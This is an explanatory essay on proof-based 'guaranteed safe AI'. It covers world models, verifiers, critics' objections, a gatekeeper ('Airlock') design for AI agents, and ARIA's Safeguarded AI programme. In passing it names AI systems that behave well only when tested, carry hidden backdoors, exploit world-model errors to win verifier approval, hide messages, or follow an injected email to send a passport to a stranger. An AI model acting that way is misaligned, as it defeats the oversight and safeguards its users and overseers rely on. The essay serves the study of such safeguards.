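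Advocates of proving AI safe argue that testing can miss failures, while a proof also covers the cases nobody tried. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a backdoor that is extremely hard to detect, and a capable system might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

### World model, specification and verifier

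A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world as a result of each thing the AI might do.
- The *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI, or one particular output of it, meets the specification according to the world model. It may also prove a limit on the probability of a violation.

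The verifier's result is an abstract guarantee in Li and colleagues' sense. The world model contains the assumptions about the environment, and Dalrymple and colleagues say it should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification. This demanding requirement amounts to a completeness statement, like the one a nurse makes by recording "no known medication allergies", except that it covers everything relevant that could happen.

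Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Where the assumptions about the environment are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Hidden inside the simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written | Partly open to inspection |
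| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | In statements that experts can read |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | In the physical theory and the limits of its validity |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world | Nowhere |

Level 5 restricts what anyone can prove, even though it sounds best. An engineer might prove that the dose limiter's program never approves more than 10 units at once, whatever the world is like, but nobody can prove that in every possible world a patient never gets more than 10 units, because some of those worlds contain a second pump. Level 5 therefore suits specifications about the machine better than requirements about the world.

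Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They hope to base guarantees on the laws of physics (level 4). Omohundro has since argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness.

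Proponents argue that proofs are necessary, while most critics argue that they are not sufficient, and both sides could be right. They disagree most over the word "guaranteed", which suggests that a proof is enough to show that a system is safe.

### Missing rules and missing measurements

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics, objects that a proof needs a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't provide one for the systems that matter here. Software is the exception, because its rules are written down. His example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal errors, but they proved nothing about the descent itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance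 of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

Biology is even harder to simulate. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless by simulating its effects on a person.

Even with complete rules, a simulation requires a description of the world's starting state. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and needed 1.4 petabytes to store the result. A whole brain at that rate would take 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would still contain errors.

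These examples are reasons to doubt that anyone can predict exactly what will happen, but a safety proof often doesn't require exact prediction. A model for Jackson's lift controller has to include how far a car coasts after the motor stops, but it can leave out the molecules in the cable. The objection is therefore strongest where nobody knows a simplification that is both manageable and safe to rely on. Human behaviour is the obvious case, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to model it in a way that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

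### Putting a number on the model's errors

One published reply is to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose that a world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. If the AI provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it does so in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This answers the complaint that no model is perfect, but the bound weakens quickly over time. If ε is one in a million and the AI acts once a second, the guaranteed probability of avoiding harm is about 92% for one day and 7% for thirty days. The true probability may be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

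Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, suggests keeping n small by proving safety for a short period and requiring a new proof before the system continues. If the new proof fails, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. This works if a safe mode exists and harm can't occur after the period ends. An insulin dose can pass a one-hour check and cause dangerously low blood sugar in the third hour, so the proof has to cover delayed effects too.

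It is also unclear where ε would come from. By the rule for clean recordings, it takes about three million error-free steps under the same conditions to show with 95% confidence that an error happens less than once in a million steps. Estimating ε this way has the same weakness as testing, because the result may not hold when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that a million safe miles by a self-driving car may be little evidence of future safety if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

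A capable AI makes the estimate even less reliable. If it searches through many plans for one that the verifier will accept, it may find one that passes only because of an error in the world model. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be too low. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger for specifications, where an AI that optimises a stand-in for "harm" can make the stand-in a worse measure of real harm. I see no reason why the same problem wouldn't affect world models.

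### Models that allow for many possible worlds

A cautious model can avoid the need for an error rate. It covers a range of things a person might do instead of predicting one, and the verifier has to show that the AI's action is safe for all of them. Such a model can be imprecise and still be correct. An upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, for example, holds whether the true figure is 20 or 45. This answers Dickson's objection wherever engineers can find a range that includes what actually happens but is still narrow enough to be useful.

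Finding a system that the verifier will accept can be difficult. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 10 metres a second takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 2.5 seconds to stop. If the model allows pedestrians to run in any direction at 3 metres a second, anyone within 7.5 metres of the car's path could be in front of it before it stops. On many streets that includes everyone on both pavements, so the verifier would reject an ordinary town speed.

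The engineer can slow the car down or assume that people on the pavement usually stay there. The second choice makes the car useful, but it brings back an assumption about human behaviour that will sometimes be false. Allowing for a wider range of possibilities makes the guarantee more reliable but leaves the AI with fewer actions it can prove safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict their results, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs to predict the outcome of one plan that works, while a verifier's model has to be right about every plan it might approve. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

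### Narrower uses and lists of permitted actions

Other replies reduce what the proof is supposed to show. Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Ammann sees better candidates in electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that people understand scientifically. This is a sensible choice of application, but it means accepting Dickson's point about other systems, because a safe grid controller doesn't make a persuasive chatbot safe.

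Critics thought Tegmark and Omohundro were proposing DNA synthesis machines that would prove a sequence harmless to humans. Omohundro replied that they had never proposed this. He said a biosafety board would decide which sequences are allowed, and the machine would provably refuse to make any others.

Allowing only the sequences on a list is a closed-world rule that errs on the safe side, because a gap in the list causes delay instead of harm. The machine's designer no longer has to model the human body, but the proof shows only that the machine follows the list. The board still has to know which sequences are safe, and someone has to prevent people from tampering with the machine or building another one without the check.

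Ammann defends a more ambitious version, in which a program rules out viral infection by checking that none of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. The test would be deliberately overcautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Checking proteins is far easier than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

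Omohundro's general answer to the complexity of the world is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Chip makers, for example, follow design rules that keep their circuits within conditions they understand. This answer is strong for locks, processors and synthesis machines, but it doesn't help with patients, voters or pedestrians, because nobody designs them.

### Whether the problem has only moved

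Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used tool for testing Python programs, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but objects to what its advocates promise. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than current tools can usefully verify. Proofs that treat its floating-point numbers as exact real numbers also don't apply to the model people run.

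This part has a good answer, because the designs that Omohundro and Ammann favour don't require anyone to prove anything about the parameters. The AI proposes an action or a piece of software together with a proof, and a much simpler program, a *gatekeeper*, checks the proof before letting the proposal through, so nobody needs to understand how the AI itself works.

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection, which is harder to answer, is that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world after the verifier has run, so the method has "just moved" the problem "around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

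Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, but this shows only that guaranteed safe AI is no worse off than its rivals in this respect, while the name suggests that it is much better off. A model also makes explicit only what its builders put into it, and the dose limiter's model left out the clock change even though it was explicit about time.

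Replacing one question with another can be worthwhile if the new one is easier to answer. Whether an AI will ever overspend is a hard question about a neural network. A gatekeeper can replace it with the question of whether the bank enforces its spending limits, which someone at the bank can answer. For a chatbot that might manipulate its users, the same approach leads to a question about human psychology that is at least as hard as the original.

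Hatfield-Dodds has also remarked that planning for monitors would be pointless if the guarantees were real. But a monitor can check whether a guarantee's stated assumptions still hold, so the criticism is fair only when someone describes the result without its assumptions.

A last objection concerns people who don't use the method. Some advocates want powerful AI to serve only as a tool that answers precise questions. Ammann suggests asking questions with exactly one correct answer, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline, which leaves it almost no room to hide a message. *Formal Verification is Overrated* counters that a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking which action to take next and having a robot carry it out. No proof about the tool can prevent this, so preventing it requires control over who can run such systems and how.

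### Contracts for AI agents

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) presents a gatekeeper design for AI agents, which it describes as a development of the guaranteed safe approach. The design deals with many of these objections by keeping the world model small.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract sets a budget of €2,000 including fees, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs inside a program called the *Airlock*, which holds the passport and a separate €300 payment for the agency. Each request goes through these steps:

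1. The agent chooses an action, such as booking a hotel for up to €900.
2. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, using the contract, a model of the booking tool and the information the agent can see.
3. The agent supplies a proof, written in Lean in the current implementation.
4. The Airlock checks the proof. If it is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent gets an error message.

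For every state consistent with the contract and with what the agent can see, the proof must show that the tool's model allows at least one outcome and that every outcome it allows satisfies the contract. Without the first requirement, an agent could get approval for an action the model doesn't cover, because "every outcome is acceptable" is trivially true when there are no outcomes. The empty theorem about SP1's SLTI instruction had the same flaw. The proof must also allow for changes that happen while the agent is preparing it.

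In the example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof for the booking and the Airlock rejects it. The agent requests a rating, gets 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock rejects that too. It can reject both actions without detecting the greed or the trick. When the agent can prove that the bookings are confirmed and the visa is granted, the agency receives its €300 without further approval from the family.

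### What the compliance theorem assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment from its start until it closes, whatever the agent requests and even if it is malicious. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- Each tool's model includes every state that can occur while the tool is running, including changes that other people cause.
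- The Airlock's own control program starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between the agent's actions.
- The Airlock runs as designed.

The Lean bugs of summer 2026 matter more for the first assumption than for ordinary mathematics, because here a hostile agent may be writing the proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring several independent checkers to agree. The second assumption is the familiar one about the environment. If a hotel can add a charge in a way the model omits, the proof doesn't cover that charge.

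None of the four is about the agent's character, which is the design's great attraction. For this to hold in practice, the agent must be able to act only through the Airlock. An agent that could log in to the payment account directly could spend money without proving anything. Information can also leave through the agent itself. If its language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sees.

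### A recorded payment and the real bill

The theorem is about the Airlock's records. Suppose the agent books two hotels at €950 each, and the records show €1,900, within the €2,000 budget. If the payment service then adds a 6% fee, the family pays €2,014, even though every proof was valid and the recorded total stayed within budget.

Two more assumptions connect the records to the world. *Fidelity* means that the records remain a valid description of what is really happening. *Adequacy* means that whenever the records are valid and satisfy the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended. Writing w for the world and s for the records, adequacy is

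(s describes w) and (s satisfies the contract) ⇒ w is safe

Together they play the part of Jackson's description of the environment, which links a specification to a requirement.

For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues show how to get this link. Before asking for a payment, the Airlock reserves the largest amount it could cost. For each payment j, let rⱼ be the amount reserved, uⱼ the spending limit that the payment service sets and aⱼ the amount it finally charges, fees included. The records are faithful if

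aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

Across all payments, the total charged can't exceed the total reserved, which the contract caps at €2,000. With a possible 6% fee, each hotel needs a reservation of €1,007. The second booking would bring the total to €2,014, so the Airlock would refuse it.

The Airlock reserves the money before requesting the payment, so a crash between the two steps leaves some of the budget unused. If it recorded payments only when the receipt arrived, the agent could spend the same money twice in the meantime. A pump that records each dose before delivering it errs on the safe side in the same way.

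The inequality aⱼ ≤ uⱼ still depends on the payment service. If the service lets merchants exceed a limit by 5%, the Airlock has to reserve the extra 5%, so somebody has to know about that rule.

Hotel ratings have a weaker link to the world. The parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and the model's rating counts as the truth for the contract. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from that model. The agent could then prove that the hotel has a rating of 8, even if the family arrives to find a bad hotel.

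### Who answers for each assumption

Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties list the remaining assumptions before signing and decide what to do about each. They can prove it from other assumptions, assign it to someone who takes responsibility for it, reduce the risk through tests or monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. For the travel contract, the list might include these entries:

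| Assumption | Who answers for it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The Airlock's provider | Isolation of the agent and checks on the running software |
| The Airlock reserves money before requesting a payment | The developer of the payment tool | A proof about the tool's code |
| The service never charges more than the limit | The payment service | Its commitment, plus evidence that it enforces limits |
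| A confirmed room stays reserved | The booking service and the hotel | Their commitment until the reservation expires |
| The contract covers what the family cares about | The family and the agency | Review before signing, and acceptance of the remaining risk |

This is an assumption register that also assigns liability. It improves on a proof that leaves readers to work out its assumptions, and it gives a company a financial reason to check its own part. If the payment service changes its rules, the register shows which contracts need to be reviewed.

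Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a promise to pay for a failure doesn't make the failure impossible. The arrangement works best when money can repair the damage. A refund can make up for an extra €14, but not for an overdose or an escaped pathogen. Some harm also falls on people who never signed the agreement. Two companies could use an Airlock to enforce a harmful agreement with proofs that are all valid.

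Ciliberto and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean but report no trial with real customers. They leave open whether people can write good contracts and whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough. Their theory covers only one agent under one contract and doesn't yet extend to several agents spending from the same budget.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA originally set out to build an AI gatekeeper that would use scientific world models and proofs to control the risks from other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple ran the programme, which began work in mid-2024.

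The programme later cancelled its machine-learning part just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies were improving their models so fast that the abilities the programme wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models.

It then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The first-round projects will run to completion, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This is useful groundwork for a world model, but a proven guarantee for a supply chain is still some way off. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited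 some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack such systems.

Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Ammann directs the programme. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that countries have become less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software and, later, verified controllers for physical systems. It is due to end in late 2027.

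ARIA says it made these changes because of the speed of AI progress, and it doesn't say that the critics were right. But the round it cancelled would have been the most direct test of whether guarantees hold in physical environments. Security software is an easier place to start because much of its environment is other software, whose rules people can read. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

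The aim has narrowed too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dalrymple says the programme does not aim to prove that an AI is safe. He compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put inside a containment vessel and use to produce something valuable. The AI works in a sealed environment, and only software that comes with a proof leaves it. This avoids the hardest objections about neural networks, but whether the container is safe remains a separate question, and the approach does not address AI systems that other people run without one.

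### What cheaper proofs change

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper in 2024, the work required to write proofs was a serious objection by itself. AI-written proofs such as lean-zip's have since greatly weakened that objection.

When AI speeds up a proof, the effect on the total time needed for a guarantee depends on what else the guarantee requires. Suppose a proof takes ten months and establishing its assumptions takes two. If AI cuts the proof to a day, the total falls from twelve months to about two. Making the proof another hundred times faster would save less than a day.

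Making proofs easier to produce does help with some assumptions. Engineers can test which assumptions a proof needs, both singly and in pairs, and repeat every proof after each software update. They can also turn assumptions about software into theorems. For example, somebody could now try to verify Lean's runtime. Each such proof removes one assumption and usually adds a more basic one about the hardware.

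Assumptions about people and physical things take longer to check because the evidence has to be collected over time. An AI can analyse 90 days of glucose readings in seconds, but somebody has to wear the sensor for 90 days first. It also can't shorten a 30-day test of pump timers.

Dalrymple notes that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover all cases. However, AI provers also create a new risk, because an AI that chooses its own theorem can make the task easier by adding an assumption. The size limit in lean-zip's first theorem was harmless and easy to see, but the condition that hid SP1's bug was harmful and hard to see. The Airlock avoids this problem for individual actions by writing the statement to be proved, so the agent can't swap it for an easier one.

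People still have to agree on the contract and the tool models that the Airlock uses to write that statement. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs, and wants tools that help people review them by searching for odd cases and hidden assumptions. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI agents to draft contracts, explain them in plain language and look for results that satisfy every clause but nobody would want. For example, if a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates and destinations, an AI could prove that it had met the contract even if it booked the family a room in the wrong city.
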